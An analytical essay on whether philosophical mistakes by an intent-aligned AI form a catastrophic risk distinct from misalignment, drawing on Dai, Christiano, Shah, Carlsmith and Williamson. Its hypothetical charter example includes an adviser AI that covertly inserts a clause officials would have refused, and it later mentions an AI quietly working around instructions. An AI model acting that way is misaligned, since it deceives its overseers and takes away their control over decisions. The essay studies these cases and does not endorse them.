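# Whether philosophical error by aligned AI is a risk distinct from misalignment

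## The question and where it came from

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence has mostly concerned machines that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. A smaller body of writing considers AI systems that sincerely try to do what people want but could still get a philosophical question wrong, or lead people to get it wrong, with results that could be permanent. Such questions include what makes an outcome good, whose interests count, and what makes a decision rational, and there is no agreed method for answering them. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether these errors are a distinct catastrophic risk or fall under familiar categories.

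In this literature, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of the whole world. The term covers extinction, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to direct its own future, and the permanent loss of most of what that future could have contained. Philosophical error mainly threatens the last of these. A civilisation could stay rich and peaceful for a million years and still count as a catastrophe if, early on, it had permanently committed itself to a badly mistaken idea of what its resources were for. Such a commitment is usually called lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that nobody can practically change once it has come about.

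A few other terms recur in the debate. An AI is intent-aligned, in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's sense, if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds, and misaligned if it is not trying to. Misuse is harm people do with an AI that carries out their wishes. Deference means leaving a decision to humans, by asking them, waiting for them or following their answer. Corrigibility is a wider disposition to accept correction and help overseers stay in control.

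### Dai's argument

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Wei Dai, a programmer and independent writer whose profile page lists an early cryptography library, a 1998 proposal for a digital currency that predates Bitcoin, and a contribution to decision theory. It was prompted by a list of arguments compiled by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who had come home from a conference in January 2019 struck by how differently the people there explained their concern about AI. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo 2019) sorted their reasons into six arguments. One of them, which Ngo credited partly to Dai, was the "human safety problem", which holds that no human is safe enough that giving them absolute power would produce a good long-term future. Ngo imagined running his own brain for a billion years, after which his values would very likely have drifted to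 something he would now reject.

Dai replied in a comment that the list had left out an argument he had been making since the early days of the field, with little success. On 10 February he reposted the comment as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). He argued that a good long-term future appears to require getting many philosophical questions right, and that those questions are hard for humans to answer. He originally saw three ways for AI to turn out well in this respect, and others later suggested two more. All five assume that everything else about the AI works.

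1. People solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI so that it can solve the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans who do the philosophy for it.
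4. Humanity agrees to halt technological progress at some point after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and then spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI help. This is the long reflection.
5. AIs stay corrigible to their users, and some of those users care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. There are enough such users to make the future mostly good, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

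Dai's reasons for doubting the first three go back to a 2013 essay. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* considers a superintelligent AI meant to make the best possible use of the universe. Such a system would need moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, and moral philosophy depends on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. It would also need sound decision theory and epistemology, or it might keep making bad decisions forever. Solving all this in advance seemed hopeless to him because human philosophers have made slow progress over decades and sometimes centuries. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. Dai could name a few, such as the puzzles that arise for agents who can be copied, but he had no way to know which others he was missing.

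Dai thought metaphilosophy was perhaps the most promising of the three, though his reason was rather weak. So few people had tried to solve it that there was no strong evidence that humans could not. There was no visible progress either. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which he posted on the same day as the 2019 argument, compares philosophy to a computer that can edit its earlier output any number of times. The computer may eventually print the right answer and never change it again, but an observer cannot tell whether this has happened. Philosophers have no equivalent of a mathematical proof to settle a dispute, and a later argument may overturn any answer they hold.

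On learning from humans, the same essay divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating some hidden mental state that changes how one does both. A machine-learning system might learn to imitate the evaluating, and its designers could then have it search for the arguments that score best. Dai doubted that this would be safe unless the system also learned the other two activities, but there are few examples of people proposing new philosophical ideas to train on, and the hidden state cannot be observed. Simulating philosophers raises another difficulty, which he had described in 2013. The AI would need enormous power before it could run the simulations, so nobody could test the arrangement safely, and it was unclear what would keep the AI from causing a disaster before the simulations produced their first answers.

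A simpler problem with the long reflection is how long it would take. Dai thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years, and remarked that strategically this is not very different from thousands. Throughout that time, every government and company that stood to gain by moving first would have to hold back.

Corrigible AI drew the most discussion under Dai's post. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, said he was most optimistic that this route would "just work". Dai saw several problems with it. Competition between AI providers would push them to give users whatever they ask for, so ordinary users would also have to be careful about philosophy. If the AIs answered to the companies instead, the companies would hold tremendous power, and power corrupts. In a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI would also have to ask its overseer many questions,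 which might themselves change the overseer's values for the worse. Dai calls this value corruption, meaning a change in values that the person would reject on good reflection.

He concludes that, given unsafe humans, competitive pressure and the difficulty of coordination, it seems hard to follow any of the five routes without something going wrong. The target that AI developers have to hit is therefore "even smaller than it might otherwise appear".

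### How strong the argument is

Dai gave no probabilities, and the difficulty of each route does not by itself show that all of them are likely to fail. If five routes were independent and each had a one in five chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about two in three. His pessimism therefore depends on the routes tending to fail together. There is some reason to think they would, since a world in which rivals race each other and people's values are easy to corrupt is bad for both the long reflection and corrigible AI. It is less clear that the same conditions would prevent a theoretical breakthrough in metaphilosophy.

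The list may also be incomplete. Shmi, the first commenter on the post, called it an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had claimed only to list the routes he and others had come up with, and that repeated failure to find an easy one is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi accepted that it was some evidence. Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* had already raised a sixth possibility, that any superintelligence might naturally take to philosophy without special effort from its builders. He set this aside because he saw no way to be confident of it ahead of time. That is a fair reason for caution, but it does not make this important possibility unlikely.

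Another commenter, William_S, disputed the opening claim. He suggested that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy, even if solving them well enough for the best possible future is very hard. Dai conceded a significant chance that humanity would get lucky in this way, but answered that someone trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe should not count on it. William_S eventually accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a lot of value is at stake, but not as a demonstration that humanity is doomed without it. That seems about right, because the argument shows how an AI project could succeed technically and still lose most of what mattered, but not how likely this is.

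Dai has not become more hopeful since. In a 2026 exchange, Dai wrote that the problem seems to need at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Another participant described his preferred plan as a pause in AI development.

### Three replies, and why the label matters

Those who deny that this is a separate risk have three main replies. The first is that an aligned AI would recognise that philosophical questions belong to the people it serves, and would leave the answers to them. The second is that philosophical competence, the ability to reach answers that hold up under further reflection, comes with general capability, so an AI powerful enough to do lasting damage would also reason well enough to avoid it. The third is that any remaining danger comes from who holds power and how societies make irreversible decisions, so it is a problem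 of governance. Shah gave early versions of all three replies in comments in 2019.

Whether philosophical error is labeled as misalignment affects who takes the problem on. In the draft of his newsletter, Shah called it a real problem that almost no one was working on, but also said that it seemed to be a question about humans rather than about AI. Both remarks may be true, and together they suggest that the problem is neglected because alignment researchers take it to be about people, while people who study ethics or institutions may take it to be about machines. Dai objected to the draft because a strong endorsement of corrigibility might discourage others from examining the alternatives themselves. Shah remained optimistic, but he removed the optimistic line from the newsletter, saying that he had no good arguments for it.

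The label also bears on whether solving alignment would be enough. In March 2019 Dai drew up a longer list of dangers, *The main sources of AI risk*, which Daniel Kokotajlo later helped to maintain. They stress that the risks are disjunctive, so removing one leaves the others in place. If philosophical error is a separate entry on such a list, a developer could solve alignment completely and still have to address it. Much then depends on what "alignment" covers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that aligning an AI with someone's instructions differs significantly from aligning it with their intentions, their ideal preferences, their interests or moral values. A company might truthfully announce that its system follows instructions, and the public might take this to mean that the system will do what is right. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking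 and value alignment*, hold that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

### The charter example

Suppose a government expects its people to settle other planets and asks an obedient AI adviser to draft a charter, a permanent rule for dividing the resources of space. The rule has to be permanent because the government wants to prevent wars over land and energy. Once the settlements exist, each will hold its share and be able to defend it, so no later government will be able to change the division.

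Drafting the charter involves moral philosophy as well as law and engineering. One possible rule gives every settlement resources in proportion to its population. Settlements then gain by growing, and the likely outcome is an immense number of people with modest lives. Another rule guarantees each person a large endowment and forbids growth beyond what the endowments can support, which leads to fewer people with excellent lives. As a crude illustration, suppose the first rule produces a trillion people whose lives score 2 each, and the second produces ten billion whose lives score 90. The larger population has more than twice the total wellbeing, two trillion points against 900 billion, but the smaller one has an average 45 times as high. Philosophers have not settled whether the total or the average should decide, or neither. The question belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral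 philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, and the government will in effect answer it by adopting any charter.

The case can go wrong in four ways.

In version one, the adviser settles the question without noticing it. It picks the proportional rule because most of the treaties and budgets it learned from divide things by headcount. It presents the choice as a technical detail, and the officials sign.

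In the second version, the adviser does notice. It explains both rules and what each would lead to, and asks the officials to decide. They choose wrongly, perhaps after an afternoon's discussion, and the adviser carries out their decision exactly.

In the third version, the adviser forms a mistaken view of its own. It argues for that view sincerely, with no wish to manipulate anyone, and so well that it persuades the officials. Neither the adviser nor the officials can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which is one ability Dai hoped a solution to metaphilosophy would give an AI.

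In version four, the adviser concludes that its instructions are immoral and acts against them, for instance by writing a clause into the charter that the officials do not understand and would have refused. The adviser has stopped trying to do what its operator wants, so intent alignment has failed, although moral reasoning caused the failure. In a December 2025 post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai described a pressure toward this kind of failure. Humans are not very good at philosophy, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters. If the AI is the better philosopher, it is hard to give it a good reason to go along.

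## What makes an error philosophical

Whether philosophical error is a distinct risk depends partly on which mistakes count as philosophical. An adviser drafting the charter could make many mistakes that have nothing to do with philosophy, such as overestimating the energy a distant star gives off or misreading a treaty. Writers draw the line in different places, and three invented mistakes show where they differ.

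- A forecast. An adviser predicts that cheap fusion power will make wars over energy rarer. Over the next thirty years they become more common.
- A population theory. An adviser holds that one future is better than another whenever it contains more total wellbeing, however thinly that wellbeing is spread. Suppose this theory is wrong.
- A theory of threats. Two powers are dividing ten units of a resource. If neither makes a binding threat, each gets five. If one binds itself to take eight or destroy everything, and the other gives in, they get eight and two. If both bind themselves, nobody gets anything. The adviser's theory is that a rational party should bind itself as early as it can. The other side's adviser holds the same theory, and both powers lose everything.

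### Questions without an established method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions "that we don't have any other established methodology for answering". On this view, a question can stop being philosophical. People once used philosophy to tackle individual questions about nature, then used it to work out how science should proceed, and scientists took over the individual questions. *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy* gives an academic version of the same idea. In its account, philosophy began some 2,500 years ago as speculation about the world in general, physics, biology and other subjects separated from it as they acquired their own methods, and philosophy is the "tumultuous leftover".

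If that is right, philosophy is hard almost by definition, because people stop calling a question philosophical once they know how to make progress on it. The slow progress behind Dai's pessimism is then slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since philosophy's successes are now counted as part of other fields. Still, people have tried to answer the remaining questions for a very long time without success.

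The population theory is a clear philosophical error on this account. One of Dai's examples is "Torture vs Dust Specks", a thought experiment about whether torturing one person would be worse than a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of a vast number of people. The answer depends on whether tiny harms, added up over enough people, can outweigh one enormous harm. The proportional charter raises the same problem with benefits instead of harms.

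The theory of threats also counts, though less obviously. Game theorists have good methods for finding a player's best move once they know what the players want and how they reason. But they have no agreed method for deciding how a rational player ought to reason, for instance about whether to carry out a threat that has already failed and would now only do damage. Dai gives the choice of a decision theory as an example of a confusing problem, and his list of matters an AI might have to decide quickly includes threats and races to commit first.

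The forecast is harder to classify, though it is at most partly philosophical. When it is made, it looks like one of Dai's confusing questions, because nobody has a reliable method for predicting what an unprecedented technology will do to international politics. But whether the wars happen will eventually show if the forecast was right, and forecasters can meanwhile improve by scoring their older predictions. Philosophical questions, as Dai describes them, are never settled this way, because a new argument may always overturn the current answer.

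A difficulty for this account is that someone nearly always claims to have a method. An economist who measures wellbeing and adds it up has a definite procedure for ranking the two charters, but other people reject it, and no further procedure would settle the disagreement. So it seems better to ask whether people agree on a method than whether one exists.

### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar cases

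Dai also connects philosophy with distributional shift, in which a machine-learning system receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Such systems tend to process these inputs as usual, whereas humans sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused, which gives them a chance to reason about it.

Joe Carlsmith's account of philosophy in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) centres on this connection. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself. He thinks people rely on intuition and habit to apply a concept in a limited range of ordinary cases, and use philosophy to extend it to the rest. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then consider someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.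 The philosopher can revise the definition or overrule the intuition, and keeps adjusting both until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This process can change existing practice as well as extend it, as when someone who has always eaten meat decides that doing so is wrong.

Not all philosophers accept this procedure, and a commenter on the essay warned that building it into the definition of the philosophy AIs are supposed to do could itself be a philosophical mistake. Carlsmith's account can accommodate this objection because he wrote only that philosophers "typically" work this way, but a designer could easily take a side in this dispute without meaning to.

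The population theory fits Carlsmith's account well. People learn to use the word "better" in choices that hardly affect how many people will ever live, but under the charter they would have to apply it to a choice between a trillion people and ten billion. Carlsmith also says that a wrong approach to decision theory could have catastrophic effects in conflict and negotiation. Threats between AIs would be unfamiliar in at least one important way, because humans can rarely prove that they will carry out a threat, whereas two programs might be able to inspect each other's code.

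Carlsmith does not count futurism as philosophy. He places both within "conceptual research", his term for any work that experiments and formal methods cannot easily check. He suspects that philosophy may be harder still to evaluate, because evaluators of forecasts can work around the lack of data by grading predictions that come due sooner or ones made long ago. In ethics, evaluators can find out what people eventually agree on, but they cannot tell from this whether the agreement is correct.

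Carlsmith also points out that most philosophical mistakes, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, do little damage. Even with an important concept such as life, the features that make a case hard to classify may also make it matter less. Someone who values living things has little reason to worry about a self-copying pattern in a simple computer simulation, whether or not it is technically alive. Population ethics seems different, because the number of people whose existence depends on the charter makes it both unfamiliar and important.

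His main example of a dangerous case is manipulation. A teacher or an advertiser has some idea of how an audience will react, but a highly capable AI might know how people would answer each possible wording of a question. Ordinary ideas about honest persuasion were not developed for that situation. To judge its own conduct, the sincere but mistaken adviser in the third version of the charter example would need a better concept of manipulation than anyone now has.

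### Weak and strong competence

Another way to draw the line is to ask whether empirical evidence could ever settle the question. In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant distinguished weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill with complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, but where a clear framework can improve predictions. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including metaethical questions about what values are, which do not seem to have any empirical grounding. The participant expected AI systems to acquire the weak kind before they far surpassed humans, and made no claim about the strong kind.

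On this scheme the forecast is a philosophical failure after all, but only of the weak kind. The population theory is a failure of strong competence, because no observation of the trillion settlers would reveal whether their existence was better than the alternative.

The theory of threats is hard to classify as empirical or philosophical. Experimenters could set programs with different theories against each other and count what each wins, but people who agree on the count can still disagree about what is rational. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Players who take only the closed box therefore usually leave with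 a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, described meeting someone who accepted all this and still argued for taking both. More experiments would not end that dispute. A common argument for taking both is that the closed box is already either full or empty, so taking the open one as well must add a thousand dollars.

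The definition of weak competence may also be too broad. The person who had asked for the distinction noted that high-energy physics fits it, because present experiments can't test some of its theories. An AI could be superb at physics and still fail to see that people would regard one of its plans as terrible. The reply was that special training might bring a system to that standard in a single field, but a system that did well in several fields without training in any of them would probably be good at this sort of reasoning in general. That is a reasonable answer about how skill spreads, but it doesn't make an untested physics theory philosophy, since physicists generally agree on what result would count against it.

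The same participant classed the safety of future AI systems as a weak question, because it concerns whether an AI would do something that an informed version of its operators would regard as terrible. This suggests a way of turning moral questions into empirical ones. The adviser could ask which charter the officials would choose if they were fully informed and had thought for long enough, instead of asking which charter is better. The answer would be a fact about the officials, although nobody could run the experiment. Whether the two questions are equivalent depends on whether there is more to a right answer than what such people would accept.

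### Philosophy as one science among others

The accounts so far all treat at least some philosophical questions as unusual. Timothy Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophers exaggerate the difference. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he argues that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. Its methods include deduction and abduction (accepting the theory that best explains what one already knows). The definition is loose, and Williamson and Sunday-Grève acknowledge in *Philosophy and Common Sense 3* (2022) that "a science, but not a natural science" describes mathematics equally well. A sympathetic reply, *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?* (2019), compares philosophy at its best to theoretical physics, which is also done in an armchair but requires extensive knowledge of the phenomena.

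On this view, an error in population ethics resembles a mathematician's false conjecture. The forecast belongs to social science, and the theory of threats belongs to an area that philosophers share with economists and mathematicians. Calling a mistake philosophical would identify the subject it belongs to, without implying that it is unusually hard to detect.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* applies this to AI. If the methods of philosophy largely overlap with those of other sciences, AIs that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy. And if philosophy advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, as Williamson believes, many copies of an AI could divide the work. The post nonetheless concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

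Dai's case against this view is that people understand mathematics and science well enough to have written down idealised versions of them. Set theory does this for mathematics. Solomonoff induction does it for science, as a theoretical procedure that predicts by weighing every hypothesis a computer program could express and favouring the simpler ones. Both are imperfect, but nothing similar exists for philosophy. This difference is real, but it may not explain much, because Solomonoff induction dates from the 1960s and science had been doing well for centuries before that.

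The commenter who described the argument over Newcomb's problem came closer to the difference that matters for safety. In this commenter's view, people get stuck in wrong answers more easily in philosophy than in other fields, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observation does not expose the mistakes. Williamson could accept this as a difference of degree. But when a decision is permanent, it matters a great deal whether a mistake is found in a week or in a thousand years.

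Williamson also disagrees with Carlsmith about what philosophers study. He thinks an epistemologist is mainly concerned with knowledge itself, not with the word or the concept, much as an ornithologist is concerned with birds. If so, the charter's question is which future is better, and how people use the word "better" is at most evidence about the answer. One reader of the post doubted Williamson's similar claim that philosophers who study parts and wholes are studying parthood itself. Parthood did not seem to this reader nearly as separate from people's concept of it as birds are from the concept of a bird, and the same doubt applies even more strongly to goodness.

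The table shows how the accounts classify the three mistakes.

| Account | Forecast | Population theory | Theory of threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No established method | At most partly philosophical | Philosophical | Philosophical where it concerns how a rational party reasons |
| Extending human concepts | Conceptual research, but not philosophy | Philosophical | Philosophical |
| Weak and strong competence | A failure of weak competence | A failure of strong competence | Some of each |
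| One science among others | A mistake in social science | Philosophical, much like a mistake in mathematics | Shared with economics and mathematics |

### Error when no answer is objectively correct

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and anti-realists deny this. If the anti-realists are right, it may seem that the officials cannot make a mistake about the charter and that an AI has nothing to get wrong.

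Dai and Christiano argued about a version of this problem while discussing Christiano's definition of alignment. Christiano had described the task as helping people's values develop in the way those people want. Dai objected that this assumed anti-realism. He thought many mathematicians would similarly object to being told that they merely have preferences about how their mathematical beliefs develop, and would say they want those beliefs to be true. He also thought the wording made the problem look too easy, since an AI would only have to follow its users' wishes about how their values should change, and made failure look too mild. If people have true values and the universe ends up serving other ones, nearly everything may be lost, whereas on Christiano's wording the universe would at least serve values that are still theirs.

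Christiano denied that anti-realism made the task easier. People's preferences about their own development can be very complicated, and they can be mistaken about them, just as they can misjudge what they want a robot to do because they lack a relevant fact. If anything, he thought realism would make the task easier, because changing opinions could be corrected against an underlying truth.

He then asked for an example of a mistake that only realists could recognise. Dai imagined a user who wants to discover their true values by some procedure and asks an AI to help. If anti-realism is true, he said, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to follow the procedure. If realism is true, the AI can also consider whether the procedure is likely to lead to the right values, and warn the user if it is not. Christiano replied that he had never meant "want" so narrowly. He distinguished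 what is good in the realist's sense, what a person wants in some idealised sense, and what the person wants at the moment. The first two seemed quite similar to him.

Suppose the officials ask the adviser to organise a week of televised debates and promise to adopt whichever charter wins, though the debates would reward the most entertaining speaker. An adviser that considered only the officials' present wishes would organise the debates, while one that considered what they would want if they understood how the debates work would warn them. An adviser looking for moral truth would warn them too. So there can be error even without objective answers, provided that people's considered judgments can differ from their present ones. Realists and anti-realists disagree here only about whether the officials could still be wrong after understanding everything relevant and reflecting for as long as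 they like. Only realists can allow for such an error, and it is hard to see how anyone would detect it.

Christiano's answer seems right for most practical purposes, but metaethics still matters. Dai has since argued that a design that is safe under one theory of morality could be disastrous under another. If moral realism is true, an AI that serves human values may have the wrong goal and should instead look for the moral truth. If realism is false, an AI that looks for moral truths could do terrible things in their name. A developer who chose the wrong design would have made a philosophical error before the AI did any moral reasoning.

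Carlsmith deals with the uncertainty by asking for "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case. People can still care about extending it in a way they recognise as their own, even though they do not understand that way well and it may be complicated and peculiar to humans. Teaching philosophy to an AI could then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics, which any intelligent species might discover. He suspects that this also holds for some questions outside ethics, such as whether an old concept still applies after science has changed its picture of the world.

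Carlsmith's standard is the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, not whatever human philosophers do today. Dai replied that people disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. He added that developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and he found neither acceptable. The appeal to reflection addresses the objection about present errors, but not the question of whose reflection should count. Carlsmith concedes that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection, and compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the older question of whom an AI should be aligned to. He does not take a strong stand on either question.

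Anti-realism about philosophical method may even make the problem more urgent, as another participant in these debates suggested. Capable AIs might find the correct way to do philosophy by themselves, if there is one. But if there is only a way that people would endorse, people may need to work out what it is before they delegate philosophy to AIs cleverer than they are.

### A working definition

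A philosophical error is a wrong answer to a question with no agreed method for settling it. An answer is wrong if it would not hold up under further reflection or if it conflicts with objective truths about the matter, supposing there are any.

"Answer" has to include unstated assumptions, such as the adviser's unexamined preference for headcount in the first version of the charter example. It should also cover unwarranted confidence. Carlsmith notes that good policy may depend on reasonable degrees of belief in several competing positions, and an adviser that treated a plausible theory as certain could do as much harm as one that believed a false theory.

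By this definition, the population theory is a philosophical error. So is the theory of threats, to the extent that it concerns how a rational party should reason rather than how a particular opponent will behave. The forecast is not a philosophical error, because everyone agrees on what would show that it is wrong.

Some cases remain unclear. The definition excludes forecasts that events can test only when it is too late, such as a prediction that a new AI system will never turn on its makers. Yet errors in these forecasts are dangerous for the same reason philosophical errors are, which is that nobody discovers them in time. Other cases are unclear because a method for answering the question may yet be found. For example, if some of the settlers were computer programs, applying a charter that divides resources by headcount would require knowing whether those programs have experiences. People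 disagree about whether that is a philosophical question or a scientific one that better instruments could answer.

The hardest case is one in which reflection could lead to different conclusions. After a century of deliberation, the officials might settle on the proportional charter under one set of rules, but on the guaranteed endowment under another, equally fair set. Either result might satisfy everyone who took part. If there is a moral truth about populations, at least one of these conclusions is mistaken. If there is none, it is unclear whether either is an error, but people who would have preferred the other charter might still have a complaint about who chose the rules.

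## Whether the error already counts as misalignment

An AI adviser that divides the resources of space by headcount, because most of the treaties it learned from do so, has made a philosophical error. Whether it is also misaligned depends on the definition of alignment, and researchers have used at least two. Some call an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want. Others use "alignment" for whatever it takes to make advanced AI turn out well, so almost any disastrous error by an AI counts as an alignment failure.

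### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano set out the narrow definition of alignment in April 2018, comparing an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect because they know too little about the world, or misjudge what the employer would mind. They may even build a misaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more about the employer would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability.

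Suppose an AI buys apples for its operator because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that the AI was trying to do what the operator wanted. On the *de re* reading, the claim means that the AI was trying to get the thing the operator in fact wanted. This is false, because the operator wanted oranges and the AI wasn't trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, the claim means that the AI was trying to do whatever fits the description "what the operator wants". This is true, although the AI was wrong about what fits it. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the AI is aligned by his definition.

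The charter example has the same structure as the fruit example, but the question is much harder. Christiano says that an aligned AI "can make errors, including moral or psychological errors". By his definition, fixing those errors is part of alignment only if the AI could not otherwise be trying to do what its operator wants.

Christiano admits that the word "aligned" hardly applies to a system too limited to recognise its operator or communicate with them. Something similar might be true of a capable system on a single subject. If an adviser has no idea that officials could care how many people will exist, it is odd to say that it is trying to do what they want on that point. It still seems right to call the adviser in version one aligned, since it is trying to serve the officials in the task as a whole, but the case is borderline.

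An aligned AI would also try to do what its operator wants about asking questions. Christiano expects it to weigh how much the decision matters to the operator, how confident it is in its own guess and how annoying the question would be, and he adds that it could get this wrong too. The adviser in version one doesn't ask about population ethics because it never occurs to it that counting heads is a choice. (How likely a capable adviser is to miss this is a question about deference, which the next section takes up.)

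Christiano thinks that "what the operator wants" is even harder to make precise than "trying". His exchange with Dai about moral realism showed that he means "wants" in an idealised sense. This makes the definition more demanding, but it doesn't make errors count as misalignment. An adviser could sincerely try to work out what the officials would want after a century of thought and still get it wrong.

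### Producing good outcomes

Dai preferred an older and broader usage, which he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He cited an article on the reference site Arbital that he believed someone at MIRI had written. It describes alignment as the "overarching research topic" of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". The article calls an AI "totally aligned" if it can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, where "value" means whatever people really do value or should. A totally aligned adviser would know which charter was better. By that standard, philosophical error is among the things alignment research is supposed to prevent.

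Christiano doubted that MIRI had used "alignment" so broadly. In 2014 its researchers had called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered basically the same as his own definition. In 2017 he had switched from "AI control" to "alignment" at the suggestion of MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who, according to Christiano, wanted a term that would let people discuss engineering without having to debate "garden-variety machine ethics and moral philosophy". If so, at least one person at MIRI favoured the word partly because it would exclude questions that Dai thought it covered.

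The 2014 phrase can support either side. Dai imagined an operator who misunderstands their own values and so asks for something harmful. An AI that obeys, he said, is aligned in Christiano's sense but is not pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano replied that doing what the operator wants is a beneficial goal, even if some of the steps turn out badly, and that no sensible definition could rule out every harmful step, since avoiding them all would take perfect knowledge of the world. Dai then suggested that alignment in MIRI's sense comes in degrees. Doing what the operator wants would be a moderate degree, and successfully working out and satisfying the operator's true values would be a much higher one. The disagreement shrank once Christiano explained that he meant "wants" in an idealised sense, though Dai still thought that most readers would be misled by the word's everyday sense.

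Christiano mainly objects that the broad definition includes far too much. Research on forecasting would count as alignment because better predictions lead to better outcomes. So would most work on AI ethics and any work on making AI more capable that happened to do some good. Dai proposed limiting the definition to problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI design may be the best way to solve. That limit is reasonable, and philosophical error would probably fall within it, but the Arbital wording includes no such limit.

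Christiano and Dai once nearly agreed on terms. Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for the whole field and "alignment" for the problem of what an AI is trying to do, and Dai said he would be content with this if everyone could switch together. But they still disagreed in a later exchange. Dai wanted the community to return to what he saw as the original meaning of "alignment", or to use another term such as "AI x-safety" where the risk of confusion was too great, while Christiano called the broad definition "extremely bad".

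A participant in a separate discussion distinguished trying to do something from achieving it, and what a human wants an AI to do from the human's true goals. Combining these distinctions gives four properties that people might call alignment. Christiano's definition, in its everyday reading, is trying to do what the human wants. The broad definition is closest to achieving the human's true goals. The participant thought a third property, trying to achieve the human's true goals, badly needed its own name. An AI with that property could refuse an instruction, or quietly work around it, for the sake of the person who gave it.

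### Motive and competence

The narrow definition comes with a view about what to work on first, so it is more than a matter of vocabulary. Shah supplied much of that view in a comment on Christiano's definition. People had commonly divided the problem of building AI that does what people want into defining the right behaviour and then building something that optimises for it. Shah preferred to ask first how to make an AI that is trying to do what people want, which he called motivation, and then how to make it competent enough to succeed, which he called competence.

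Shah had several reasons for dividing the problem this way. People already know what good motivation looks like, since anyone can imagine a human who is sincerely trying to help, but nobody can imagine one who could write down the ideal behaviour for another person's goals. A powerful enough optimiser may also exploit a slight error in the definition it is given, with terrible results, whereas slightly wrong motives might not matter much. Finally, the division isolates what Shah considered the major, urgent difficulty. A well-motivated AI would certainly make mistakes, but they seemed to him much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as a well-motivated AI that builds a badly motivated successor.

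Dai agreed with most of this but objected to the last reason. He thought the division moves some crucial and urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", where they sound less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel he was implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities.

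Incompetence usually causes small problems. If an AI books the wrong flight, the traveller finds out and books another. But the charter example is designed so that nobody can correct the mistake, and the amount at stake doesn't depend on how malicious the adviser is. Shah allowed an exception, so he did not think mistakes by well-motivated systems were always harmless. He and Dai disagreed about how many such exceptions there are, and the distinction between motive and competence cannot settle that.

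Christiano agreed that it was bad to use "a definitional move" to raise or lower the priority of research, and said he should not have written that he disliked the broad definition partly because it included less urgent problems. He still thought the problems were conceptually different and that people should be able to discuss, solve and compare them separately. Later in the exchange he decided that his original wording was roughly what he had meant, since a broad category mixes important problems with unimportant ones.

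Dai had drafted a list of ways aligned AIs might unintentionally corrupt human values, including by giving people wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, but thought that from a technical point of view it was even further from alignment than other safety problems, so it "deserves a separate name". Shah came to a similar conclusion, and suspected that Dai was talking about making the future go well while he himself was talking about getting AIs to do what people want.

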